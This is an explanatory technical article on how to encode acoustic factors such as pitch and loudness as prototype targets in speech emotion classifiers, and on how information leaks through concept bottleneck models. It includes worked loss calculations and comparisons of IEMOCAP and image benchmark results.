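One-hot codes have their own redundancy because, as *Binarsity* (2017) points out, the coordinates for each factor always add up to 1. You could add 1 to all three pitch weights for "angry" and subtract 1 from all three loudness weights without changing any logit. Pitch would then appear to favour anger more, and loudness less. Real embeddings match their codes only approximately, so a shift like this does affect the training loss, but the effect may be small. It is therefore safer to compare the weights of two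 levels of the same factor than the weights of two factors.

One advantage of this redundancy is that the output layer doesn't need a bias (a constant added to each logit), and the one used by Almudévar and colleagues has none. A one-hot code always sums to 1, so the layer's weights can supply the constant. With ordinal codes, a recording that is low on every factor has zeros in all its named coordinates, so they add nothing to any logit. A classifier that uses ordinal codes should therefore have a bias.

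### When medium is different from halfway

Suppose medium loudness should add 2 to the logit for "neutral", while low and high loudness should add nothing. One-hot weights of 0, 2 and 0 achieve this. Ordinal weights of 2 and −2 also achieve it, because low loudness (00) gives 0, medium (10) gives 2 and high (11) gives 2 − 2 = 0.

When a single coordinate encodes loudness as 0 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, an output weight of w contributes 0, w/2 and w respectively. The contribution of medium is always halfway between the other two, so the output layer can only model a linear effect of loudness.

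Softmax makes up for this in some cases. Suppose that at low, medium and high loudness, the logit of "sad" is 3, 0 and −3, that of "angry" is −3, 0 and 3, and that of "neutral" is always 1. The most probable emotion is then "sad" at low loudness, "neutral" at medium and "angry" at high. But when all the logits change linearly with loudness, a class cannot be less probable in the middle than at both ends. Its probability is 1 divided by a sum of exponentials, one for each class, and this sum can never rise and then fall as loudness increases.

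Few of Almudévar and colleagues' sad recordings had medium pitch, which suggests that this pattern may well occur in real speech. In one of their examples, medium pitch lowered the probability of "sad". An encoder trained with a single pitch coordinate could still represent such an effect in a free coordinate, but the explanation of the prediction would then show an effect of pitch as the effect of an unnamed coordinate.

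These comparisons between codes follow from arithmetic. Almudévar and colleagues trained their emotion classifier only on one-hot codes, so they did not test whether an ordinal or continuous code would have made it more accurate.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) later used different codes for different kinds of property: one-hot codes for categories, a single coordinate for continuous values, and plus or minus a constant for yes-or-no properties. They multiplied all the codes by 3, which raises the squared distance between two categories from 2 to 18. Their encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate, so unscaled codes would have overlapped heavily.

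### A code that keeps the exact value

Piecewise linear encoding combines the advantages of ordinal and continuous codes. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, divide a factor's range into bands and give each band a coordinate. For a band that runs from a to b, the coordinate of a measurement x is:

- 0 if x is below a
- (x − a) ÷ (b − a) if x is inside the band
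- 1 if x is above b

Suppose the quietest and loudest training recordings are at −38 and −10 LKFS, with cuts at −26 and −20 as before. A recording at −23 is above the first band and halfway through the second, so its code is (1, 0.5, 0). The recording at −17 from the worked example becomes (1, 1, 0.3). The two recordings on either side of −20 become (1, 0.98, 0) and (1, 1, 0.01). The squared distance between their codes is about 0.0004, compared with 2 for one-hot codes.

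A linear output layer can now give each band its own slope, so loudness can have a nonlinear effect without sudden jumps. For example, with weights of 2, 0 and −2, the contribution to "neutral" rises from 0 to 2 across the low band, stays at 2 across the medium band and falls back to 0 across the high band.

Gorishniy and colleagues found that such codes could substantially improve neural networks on several tabular data sets. They used the codes as inputs, though, and the codes may not work equally well as targets for a speech embedding. The codes are also harder to explain than one-hot codes, because a loud recording has large values in all three coordinates instead of in a single coordinate that means "loudness is high".

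The same paper also describes using a small decision tree for each factor to place the cuts where the labels change most, instead of at quantiles. If anger became much more common above −18 LKFS, the tree would probably put a cut there. These levels should predict the label better, but they would have to be recalculated for every new task. *TALENT* (2024), a software toolbox for tabular data, includes quantile-based and label-based versions of piecewise linear encoding, and a quantile-based ordinal code.

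### Soft codes for borderline recordings

A simpler way to avoid jumps is to keep the one-hot code but split the 1 between two levels when a measurement is close to a cut. For example, the share given to "high" could rise steadily from 0 at −21 LKFS to 1 at −19. A recording at −20.1 would then have the code (0, 0.55, 0.45) and one at −19.9 would have (0, 0.45, 0.55). The squared distance between these codes is 0.02. The width of the transition should reflect the measurement error, so that each share is roughly the probability that its level is the true one.

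Wu and colleagues did something similar in words, adding "likely" or "may" to a description when a measurement was near a threshold.

Encoders trained on hard codes also produce soft values. If an encoder cannot distinguish −20.1 from −19.9, its best output for both is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Almudévar and colleagues show a recording for which the medium and high loudness coordinates were both active, and suspect that its loudness lay between the two levels. They do not give its measured loudness, so the output may instead reflect the encoder's uncertainty. Soft targets do not remove this ambiguity, but they avoid training the encoder to make a distinction that the measurement cannot support.

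### Mixed training examples

Mixup, a common technique in audio classification, trains a network on blends of two recordings, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Every blend needs a prototype, so Almudévar and colleagues propose making the function from labels and factors to prototypes linear in each input. The prototype of a blend is then the same blend of the two recordings' prototypes. If 70% of a mixed example comes from a loud recording and 30% from a quiet one, its loudness target is 0.7 × (0,0,1) + 0.3 × (1,0,0) = (0.3, 0, 0.7).

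The measurements must be converted to codes before they are blended, because sorting into levels is not linear. For example, two recordings at −15 and −31 LKFS have an average loudness of −23 LKFS, which counts as medium even though neither recording is medium.

Mixup also conflicts with the meaning of the named coordinates. Averaging the waveforms of recordings at −15 and −35 LKFS gives a sound at about −21, because the quiet recording adds almost nothing. The blend's loudness level is medium, but its target would be half low and half high. Measuring the loudness again after mixing would fix this, but the same fix would not work for pitch, because two people talking at once do not have a single pitch. Almudévar and colleagues used mixup to recognise spoken keywords, where each prototype stood for a word, and do not report using it for emotion. Mixup is probably best left out when embeddings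 have named acoustic factors.

### How many levels to use

In *VowelPrompt*, Wang, Hanna and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of how many levels to use. They measured pitch, intensity and duration in each vowel, adjusted the values for speaker and vowel type, sorted them into quantile levels and described them in words to a language model. With fine-tuning on IEMOCAP, weighted F1 was 71.1% for two levels, 72.0% for three, 73.5% for five and 72.3% for eight. Five levels were also best on a second corpus and without fine-tuning. Tsangko and colleagues also used five quantile levels for loudness and pitch, but did not compare different numbers of levels.

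Both studies gave the levels to a language model as text, where a fifth level adds only a few words. In an embedding, each level of a one-hot code takes up a coordinate. Three factors with five levels each would use 15 of the 16 coordinates in a 16-dimensional embedding, or 12 with ordinal codes. A larger embedding would leave more coordinates free, but finer levels also mean fewer examples of each combination. The four-emotion version of IEMOCAP has 5,531 recordings from both men and women. If the factors were independent, there would be about 205 recordings for each of the 27 combinations of three levels, and 44 for each of the 125 combinations of five.

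Rare combinations are less of a problem for joined codes than these counts suggest. The encoder learns the target for high loudness from every loud recording, whatever its pitch. A combination that never occurs in training, such as low pitch with high loudness, still has a prototype made of parts that occur in other combinations. However, an encoder that has learned to associate high pitch with loudness may give a loud, low-pitched voice the wrong code.

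Three levels per factor are a reasonable starting point for a corpus of this size. More are worth trying if each level would still have plenty of recordings from several speakers and the measurements are precise enough. Measuring pitch with two different trackers is one way to check precision. If they often put the same recording in different levels, the levels are too narrow. When a combination of levels is rare, using two levels for one factor reduces the number of combinations from 27 to 18.

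### Applying the cuts to new recordings

The cuts should come from the training recordings alone, since cuts that depend on test recordings give the classifier information about data it should not have seen. In five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the corpus serves once as the test set, this means calculating the cuts five times. A recording close to a cut may then be labelled medium in one fold and high in another.

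After training, the classifier predicts without the cuts, because the encoder computes the named coordinates directly from the sound. These coordinates reflect the levels the encoder learned. The cuts should still be saved with the model, because they are needed to check whether the coordinates agree with the measurements.

Recalculating the cuts for each new batch of recordings would be a mistake. It would label a third of every batch as loud, even if all the callers were shouting, and the encoder would still use the old levels. But if the old cuts are kept and a new microphone records 6 dB more quietly, every voice that should measure between −26 and −20 LKFS will count as low. Correcting the recording level before the audio reaches the encoder, or retraining with recordings from the new microphone, fixes this.

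Speaker-specific thresholds need a fallback for new speakers. Wu and colleagues calculated separate thresholds for each speaker and used the overall thresholds for people with few recordings. This works when software writes the levels into a prompt, but an encoder that receives only audio has the same difficulty as with speaker normalisation.

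## Training the classifier towards the codes

Each training recording has an emotion label and a prototype. Training should teach the classifier to predict the label and to place the recording's embedding close to the prototype. Almudévar and colleagues pursue both aims by adding one term to the ordinary loss.

### The loss

Each recording has an embedding z with k coordinates (here k = 16) and a prototype p, which a prototype function computes from the recording's factor levels. Training changes the encoder and the output layer, but the prototype function has no trainable parameters, so each recording keeps its target p throughout.

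The loss for one recording is:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × |z − p|²

The term |z − p|² is the squared distance between the embedding z and the prototype p, calculated by summing the squared differences between their coordinates. The number λ, chosen before training, sets how much this distance counts compared with the cross-entropy.

Almudévar and colleagues set λ to 1/k, or 1/16, which averages the squared differences over the coordinates. This makes the second term quite small. Suppose an encoder ignored the sound and always gave each named coordinate its average target of 1/3, with zeros in the free coordinates. Its squared distance from the target would be 2/3 for each factor and 2 for all three, so the second term would be 2/16 = 0.125. A classifier that gives all four emotions the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 4 = 1.386. Starting from these values, learning every level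 perfectly would lower the loss by less than a tenth as much as learning every emotion perfectly.

### One training step

The recording in the worked example has low pitch, medium pitch variation and high loudness. Suppose the speaker was angry, and that only two of the 16 coordinates have output weights other than zero. These weights are invented:

| Coordinate | Angry | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
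| High loudness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One free coordinate | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts from initial parameter values and repeats the following steps until the parameters settle.

1. Take a small batch of recordings with their labels and factor levels.
2. Run the encoder on each one. Say that it gives our recording 0.7 for low pitch, 0.6 for medium pitch variation, 0.5 for high loudness, 0.2 for the free coordinate and 0 for everything else.
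3. Compute the logits, which are 0.7 for "angry", −0.2 for "happy", 0 for "neutral" and −0.5 for "sad". Softmax gives "angry" a probability of 0.454, so the cross-entropy is 0.790.
4. Compute the prototype and measure the distance. The four differences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.54, and a sixteenth of that is 0.034. The loss is 0.824.
5. Average the loss over the batch, then change the encoder and the output weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

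To find that direction, the training program calculates how moving each coordinate of the embedding would change the loss. We can think of each term of the loss as pulling on the coordinate. The cross-entropy's pull is the coordinate's weight for the correct emotion minus the average of its weights for all four emotions, with each weight counted in proportion to that emotion's predicted probability. The prototype's pull is 2λ × (p − z), which here is an eighth of the remaining distance to the target.

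| Coordinate | Value | Target | Pull of the cross-entropy | Pull of the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pitch | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Medium pitch variation | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| High loudness | 0.5 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.063 |
| Free coordinate | 0.2 | 0 | 0.731 | −0.025 |

The cross-entropy and the prototype-distance term both push the high-loudness coordinate up, but the cross-entropy pushes 11 times as hard. On the free coordinate they push in opposite directions, and the cross-entropy's push is much stronger. The imbalance is usually smaller at the start of training, because output weights normally start close to zero. Only the cross-entropy changes the output weights, since the distance to the prototype does not depend on them.

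### Where each coordinate comes to rest

A coordinate stops moving when its two pulls cancel. This happens when the cross-entropy's pull equals 2λ × (z − p), which rearranges to:

z = p + (1 ÷ 2λ) × pull of the cross-entropy

With λ = 1/16, the multiplier 1/(2λ) is 8, so each coordinate settles at a distance from its target equal to eight times the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to that coordinate.

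This derivation assumes that training can adjust each recording's embedding separately. A real encoder receives only the sound, not the label. If it cannot distinguish several recordings, it gives them all the same embedding, and the formula holds for their average target and average pull. The formula therefore gives the direction in which the loss pushes the embedding, but the encoder can move the embedding that way only as far as the sound reveals the emotion.

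The pull shrinks as a coordinate moves, because the correct emotion becomes more probable. With the output weights held fixed, the free coordinate of our angry recording settles at 0.92 and its high-loudness coordinate at 1.81. The probability of "angry" is then 0.91.

A happy recording with the same factor levels has the same prototype. Its free coordinate settles at −1.95 and its high-loudness coordinate at 0.99, with a probability of 0.80 for "happy". Both recordings have the same loudness level and a target of 1, but their high-loudness coordinates differ by 0.82, so a value of 1.81 reflects partly loudness and partly anger.

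Information about the label can leak into a named coordinate in this way. The loss does not restrict such information to the free coordinates, since moving a named coordinate 0.5 away from its target increases the loss exactly as much as moving a free one by 0.5. The amount of leakage in a trained model has to be measured.

### Why a target of zero leaves the free coordinates active

The seven free coordinates have a target of zero, but they can still be useful, because each one settles at eight times the cross-entropy's pull on it. That pull disappears only if moving the coordinate would not improve the prediction, for example because its weights are the same for every emotion. Almudévar and colleagues likewise say that training will create differences between emotions in these coordinates if such differences help to lower the cross-entropy. In the predictions that they examined, the free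 coordinates were mostly far from zero, and one seemed to track whether the emotion was positive or negative.

A second reason is that training can change the weights, which the formula holds fixed. Halving a free coordinate and doubling its weights leaves every logit unchanged but cuts the coordinate's penalty to a quarter. A small coordinate with large weights can therefore affect the prediction as much as a large coordinate with small ones. Weight decay, a common extra penalty on large weights, discourages this rescaling.

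Almudévar and colleagues write that without free coordinates, the classifier would predict from the named factors alone and would generally be less accurate. They report no experiment on this, and the first claim does not follow from their loss. If we remove the free coordinate from the example, the high-loudness coordinate settles at 2.37 for the angry recording and 0.20 for the happy one. The gap grows from 0.82 to 2.17 because the network can now separate the two recordings only through the named coordinate. Removing the free coordinates can therefore make the named ones less reliable.

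The same problem affects another of their suggestions, that free coordinates close to zero would show that no other factors influence the prediction. Other factors might still influence it through the named coordinates. A free coordinate may also hold a second copy of loudness, in which case an explanation would attribute some of the effect of loudness to an unnamed coordinate.

### The experiment on IEMOCAP

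Each of IEMOCAP's five sessions has one woman and one man (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023, *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*). Almudévar and colleagues used the five-fold cross-validation of SUPERB, a benchmark of speech tasks, and Antoniou and colleagues list the SUPERB result among those that keep test speakers out of the training data. With the men left out, each fold would then test on one woman and train on at most four.

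Almudévar and colleagues used an ECAPA-TDNN encoder with 16 output coordinates. They trained one classifier with the prototype loss and an otherwise identical one with cross-entropy alone.

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 54.86% |
| Cross-entropy and fixed prototypes | 55.53% |

They call this similar performance, which is fair. In the usual four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, neutral is the most common emotion, at 31% of recordings, so both classifiers do much better than always guessing it. They differ by only 0.67 percentage points. *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (2022) describes the corpus as split roughly equally between women and men, which would leave about 2,800 of the 5,531 recordings. The difference would then be about 19 correct answers. If exactly one of the two classifiers were right on a fifth of the recordings, chance alone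 would typically produce a difference of about 23.

So the experiment does not show that prototypes improve accuracy. It doesn't rule out a small loss either, because Almudévar and colleagues give a single figure for each classifier, with no spread over folds or random seeds. Other work on IEMOCAP suggests that the spread could be large. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (*From Generative to Discriminative*, 2026) found standard deviations in accuracy of 1.8 to 3.7 points between folds, which they attribute to some speakers being harder than others. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) also gives a mean and standard deviation over the five sessions.

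Since both classifiers are tested on the same speakers, the most useful figure would be the difference between them within each fold, repeated with several seeds. Watawana and colleagues used a paired test of this kind. A change to their speech-only system raised its average F1 over the four emotions from 70.1% to 72.8%. That gain was statistically significant, but it was four times the size of the difference here.

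More seriously, readers cannot tell from the accuracy whether the embedding is disentangled. Almudévar and colleagues do not report how often the named coordinates matched the measured levels of test recordings. Nor do they give a disentanglement score, such as the minimality and sufficiency measures that Almudévar and Ortega proposed the same year. They tested the design on one corpus, with one value of λ and one embedding size, and describe it as an illustrative example.

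The paper also uses fixed prototypes that are not based on acoustic factors. Each class has its own target, at right angles to all the others. Over three runs on ESC-50 (environmental sounds) and Speech Commands (spoken keywords), these prototypes beat cross-entropy by 0.5 to 0.7 points in three of four comparisons and trailed it by 0.6 points in the fourth.

### How the accuracy compares with recent results

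Newer systems score far higher on IEMOCAP, mostly because they start from encoders already trained on large amounts of speech. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-Guided Shared-Specific Tri-View Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared three kinds of input: two conventional ones, spectrograms (the energy at each frequency over time) and MFCCs (a compact summary of the spectrum's shape), and the output of HuBERT, a pretrained speech model. Watawana and colleagues connected the encoder of Whisper, a pretrained transcription model, to a large language model.

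| System | Input | Speakers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almudévar and colleagues, fixed prototypes | Mel-frequency energies | Women | 55.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | MFCCs | Both sexes | 54.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Spectrogram | Both sexes | 56.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | HuBERT | Both sexes | 72.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | All three | Both sexes | 74.2% |
| Watawana and colleagues | Whisper, speech only | Both sexes | 72.4% |
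| Watawana and colleagues | Whisper, with transcript and previous utterance | Both sexes | 76.8% |

The 2025 results that these two groups cite are in a similar range. Huang and colleagues list systems at 68.1% and 69.3%. Watawana and colleagues list one that used 739 hours of additional speech data and reached 77.6% when each emotion counted equally.

The prototype classifier is therefore about as accurate as the 2026 networks that use conventional inputs without pretraining. But a lack of pretraining does not fully explain its score. Antoniou and colleagues retrained a small network on MFCCs from scratch and obtained 71.4% over ten folds, with test speakers kept out of the training data. Their network was trained on recordings of both sexes and on more speakers in each fold, which must have helped, but a better-suited network may also explain part of the difference.

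Differences in protocol can easily change accuracy by ten points. One network that Antoniou and colleagues examined had a published accuracy of 73.7% with randomly divided recordings. Its accuracy fell to 63.8% when they kept the test speakers out of the training data and restored the happy recordings that the original study had dropped. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) also found that random folds on IEMOCAP give optimistic results for audio.

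Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this effect on other corpora by training the same models with and without the test speakers. Holding out the speakers lowered accuracy by 6.9 to 63.1 points. The largest drops came on a corpus of four speakers, where a model could learn from at most three. On each corpus, most of the models trained from scratch lost more accuracy than the one with a pretrained encoder. A classifier trained on four women without pretraining is therefore likely to lose more accuracy on new speakers than one with more training speakers or a pretrained encoder.

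Using only women also changes the task, but it's hard to know whether it makes it easier or harder. Pitch varies less between speakers when they are all women, which should help. But *EMOVOME* (2024) reports a model whose average recall on IEMOCAP emotions was 5.9% higher for men than for women, though it was tested on only two speakers. The prototype classifier's 55.5% is therefore best compared with its own baseline of 54.9%.

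It is not known how much accuracy the named coordinates would sacrifice with a pretrained encoder. Such an encoder captures much more information about emotion than three factors can express. The free coordinates may hold the extra information, so that accuracy does not drop, but a better encoder can also reduce the cross-entropy further by moving the named coordinates further from their codes.

### Choosing λ

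The multiplier 1 ÷ 2λ sets how far a given pull from the cross-entropy shifts a coordinate from its code value. Values of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1 for λ give multipliers of 32, 8, 2 and 0.5. If the pull is typically about 0.1 by the end of training, λ = 1/16 would allow a shift of about 0.8, nearly the whole difference between a 0 and a 1 in the code. With λ = 1, the shift would be only 0.05.

However, raising λ also restrains the free coordinates, which makes the classifier's predictions less accurate, so the pulls stay larger. One remedy is to use a high λ for the named coordinates and a low λ for the free ones. The results for the two example recordings follow, again with the output weights held fixed.

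| λ, named | λ, free | High loudness, angry | High loudness, happy | Probability of "angry" for the angry recording | Probability of "happy" for the happy recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/16 | 1.81 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

A high λ for all coordinates reduces the gap in the loudness coordinate from 0.82 to 0.31 but makes both predictions much less certain. A high λ for the named coordinates alone reduces the gap to 0.08 and barely lowers the certainty, because the free coordinate separates the emotions. In real training the output weights would also adapt, so the numbers would differ. Almudévar and colleagues used one λ for all coordinates and did not try separate values.

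If λ is too low, the named coordinates will often disagree with the measured levels of held-out recordings. Their squared distance from the codes may stay close to 2, the value for an encoder that ignores the sound. A subtler sign is that the average loudness coordinate varies with emotion among recordings with the same loudness level. If λ is too high, accuracy falls below that of the classifier trained on cross-entropy alone, and the free coordinates shrink towards zero.

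Poor agreement with the measured levels can mean that λ is too low. If agreement stays poor even when λ is 1 or more, the encoder probably cannot recover the factor from its input, perhaps because preprocessing has removed the recording level.

### Choosing the size of the embedding

Setting λ to 1/k makes the strength of the prototype's pull depend on the size of the embedding, because the multiplier becomes k/2. Enlarging the embedding from 16 to 192 coordinates, a common size in speaker recognition, raises the multiplier from 8 to 96. The named coordinates can then drift much further, even though their codes are the same. It is safer to test several values of λ and keep the chosen one fixed when the embedding grows.

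The factors and their codes determine the number of named coordinates, which leaves only the number of free ones to choose. Four logits have only three independent differences, so three free coordinates are enough for the output layer to produce any prediction without using the named ones. Adding more doesn't extend the range of possible predictions, but it allows the free coordinates to store the same information with a smaller increase in squared distance. For example, if the weights are equal, shifting seven coordinates by 0.3 each has the same effect on the logits as shifting one by 2.1, but adds only 0.63 to the squared distance instead of 4.41.

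Seven free coordinates are therefore more than enough for four emotions. That should reduce the pressure on the named coordinates, but it also makes it easier for the classifier to ignore them. One way to check for this is to replace the named coordinates of held-out recordings with their averages and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier is not relying on the coordinates named for pitch and loudness, and an explanation based on them would have little to do with the prediction.

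If the classifier has too few free coordinates, its accuracy falls, or its named coordinates begin to differ between emotions at the same factor level. Training it with zero, three and seven free coordinates, at the same λ, would show which of these happens on a given corpus.

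## Deciding how strictly predictions must pass through the named factors

The output layer of Almudévar and colleagues' 2024 emotion classifier uses nine named coordinates and seven free ones, so named factors such as pitch and loudness explain only part of each prediction. Dropping the free coordinates would force every prediction through the named ones. This would usually lower accuracy, and the named coordinates could still pick up information about emotion beyond the factors they are named for.

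### From free coordinates to hard bottlenecks

The designs differ in what reaches the output layer. Here they are from loosest to strictest, for an example with three factors of three levels each.

| Design | What the output layer receives |
|---|---|
| Named and free coordinates | Nine numbers trained to match the factor codes, plus others that can hold anything |
| Concept bottleneck | Nine numbers trained to predict the factor levels |
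| Hard bottleneck | The three predicted levels |

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a simple way to build a concept bottleneck. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one output for each human-named property, or concept, and the rest of the network uses only that layer. "High loudness" could be one such concept. Their joint loss is:

loss = label loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

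Here λ sets how much the concepts count in training compared with the label. If λ is 0, the network is trained only on the label, like an ordinary classifier. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, in which the encoder is first trained on the concepts alone and the output layer is then trained on the encoder's predictions. In independent training, the output layer learns from the true concept values and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use.

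Koh and colleagues tested all three on two image tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. The other was identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Training | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
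| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. On the birds it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 points. Joint training recovered most of that accuracy, although it predicted the attributes only slightly better than sequential training did (3.1% wrong against 3.4%). Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore have come from information other than the attributes.

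A hard bottleneck rounds the encoder's outputs to levels before passing them to the output layer, which then amounts to a table with one row for each of the 27 combinations of levels. Two recordings in the same row always get the same prediction.

Even a hard bottleneck can leak extra information through errors in the predicted factor levels. If the emotion loss also trains the encoder, the encoder may learn to output "high loudness" for a moderately loud angry voice, because this error improves the emotion prediction. Training the encoder only on the factor levels stops the emotion loss from encouraging such errors.

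In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) consider independent training usually the best way to limit such effects. It may require concept labels for both parts of the model, but this is hardly a problem for pitch and loudness, which software can measure in every recording. Over 80% of the surveyed papers used only images, and the survey's list of input types does not include audio, so most of the evidence on strictness comes from outside speech.

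### How a concept bottleneck leaks

Suppose a single coordinate z predicts whether a recording is loud. The network turns z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The encoder outputs z = 3 for loud happy recordings and z = 6 for loud angry ones.

| | Coordinate | Probability of "loud" | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud and happy | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Loud and angry | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

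Both recordings are loud and the network correctly predicts this, so its concept accuracy is perfect. But the output layer receives the value itself, 3 or 6, and can use the difference to tell anger from happiness. An explanation would then attribute an effect to loudness when it comes from some other cue to anger. The concept loss doesn't prevent this, and is slightly lower for the larger value.

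In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the concept loss, which trains a coordinate to contain all the information about its concept but does not restrict it to that information. In the worst case, a coordinate could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

Their measure of leakage compares two classifiers that predict a property not covered by the model's concepts. One receives only the true concept values, while the other also receives the embedding. If the embedding holds nothing beyond the concepts, it should not help. Suppose the property has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the concepts leaves 1.8 bits, and knowing the embedding as well leaves 1.3. The embedding has removed 0.5 bits, or 25% of the original uncertainty. We can call this percentage the leftover information.

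Researchers have also evaluated leakage with other information measures and with tests that change concept values, but Knab and colleagues found no standard method. They also report that continuous concept values leak more easily than discrete ones, as the example suggests.

### The minimal concept bottleneck model

Almudévar and colleagues' 2025 remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a loss term that penalises anything in a coordinate that its concept cannot predict. A small function maps each concept value to an expected coordinate value. If the function maps "loud" to 3 and the encoder outputs 6 for a loud, angry recording, the term penalises the difference.

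The size of the penalty comes from comparing two probability distributions. The encoder computes a value f(x) from the input x and adds random noise, so the coordinate follows a bell-shaped distribution centred on f(x). The function assigns to each concept value c another bell-shaped distribution, centred on a code g(c). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The formula for two bell curves contains terms for their widths and a term for the distance between their centres. If both have the same fixed standard deviation σ, the width terms cancel, leaving:

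divergence = |f(x) − g(c)|² ÷ 2σ²

Training therefore only has to reduce the squared distance between the encoder's output and the code. The complete loss is:

loss = label loss + β × concept losses + γ × squared distances to the codes

The last term has the same form as the prototype term in the 2024 loss. That loss has no separate term for predicting the factors, but one isn't strictly necessary, because a coordinate close to its code already indicates the level. The 2025 derivation shows that keeping the coordinate close to its code also keeps other information out. In the loudness example, moving the coordinate from 3 to 6 reduces the concept loss by 0.046 but adds 9γ to the distance term.

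Because of the noise, the distance limits how much extra information a coordinate can hold. Almudévar and colleagues prove that the average divergence is an upper bound on how much a coordinate reveals about the input beyond its concept. For example, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and an average squared distance of 0.5, a coordinate can hold at most 0.36 bits of extra information.

The 2024 classifier adds no noise, so this bound does not apply to it. Its loudness coordinate could be 1.0 for happy recordings and 1.1 for angry ones. That deviation would add almost nothing to the training penalty, and a large output weight could magnify the difference. In the 2025 model, noise ten times as large as the difference would mostly hide it. The two designs also differ in other ways.

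| | 2024 emotion classifier | 2025 minimal concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Loss terms | Label, squared distance | Label, concepts, squared distance |
| Weight of the squared distance | 1/16 | 0.05 to 5, depending on the data |
| Code for a yes-or-no concept | Not used | −3 or 3 |
| Code for a category | One-hot | One-hot, multiplied by 3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | None | 1 |
| Free coordinates | Seven | None |
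| Tested on | Emotional speech | Images |

The largest weight, 5, is 80 times the one in the emotion classifier.

It is unclear whether the codes in the 2025 paper stayed fixed during training. The method section and training algorithm fix them in advance, but the appendix describes the function that produces them as a small neural network that adds eight parameters per concept. If the experiments trained this network, the codes could have changed, unlike the 2024 prototypes.

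### What the stricter loss cost on images

The clearest results are on MPI3D, a set of images of objects with seven controlled properties. The models had to predict an object's shape. Their concepts were the object's colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. The researchers left the object's horizontal position out of the concepts, but filtered the images so that this position and the concepts together determined the shape. They also left out the object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to its shape.

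| Model | Leftover information: horizontal position | Leftover information: vertical position | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Hard bottleneck, autoregressive | 28.2% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Hard bottleneck, stochastic | 24.3% | 7.0% | 24.2% |
| Minimal bottleneck, low γ | 10.7% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium γ | 6.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
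| Minimal bottleneck, high γ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The ordinary concept bottleneck predicted shape with 99.9% accuracy, even though its four concepts were poor predictors of shape. It must have obtained the horizontal position through coordinates named for other things. All the models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so checking concept accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The two hard bottlenecks account for dependencies between concepts in different ways. Both left about as much extra information in the embedding as the ordinary concept bottleneck did, but rounding kept that information from reaching the output layer. Explanations of such a model's predictions should therefore use the predicted levels rather than the embedding coordinates behind them, which still contain the extra information.

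The strictest minimal bottleneck removed the extra information from the embedding itself and had nearly the same accuracy as the hard bottlenecks. Since two different ways of blocking leakage both gave about 24%, that is probably close to the highest accuracy possible from the concepts alone.

A small leak can be enough for accurate predictions. With the low γ, the leftover information about horizontal position was only 10.7%, but accuracy was 92.7%. Information about vertical position disappeared completely even at this setting, because keeping it increased the penalty without improving the prediction.

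On the other four image sets, the move from an ordinary concept bottleneck to the strictest minimal one had very different effects.

| Image set | Leftover task-related information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

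The minimal bottleneck barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely on highly varied data, and suspect that success depends on the encoder's capacity. Emotional speech is also highly varied, so we should not expect 0.0% leakage there. Nobody seems to have tested the method on speech.

### Why incomplete factors make the price unavoidable

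The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% is extreme because the researchers withheld a property that the task needed. But some loss is unavoidable whenever the named factors do not determine the label.

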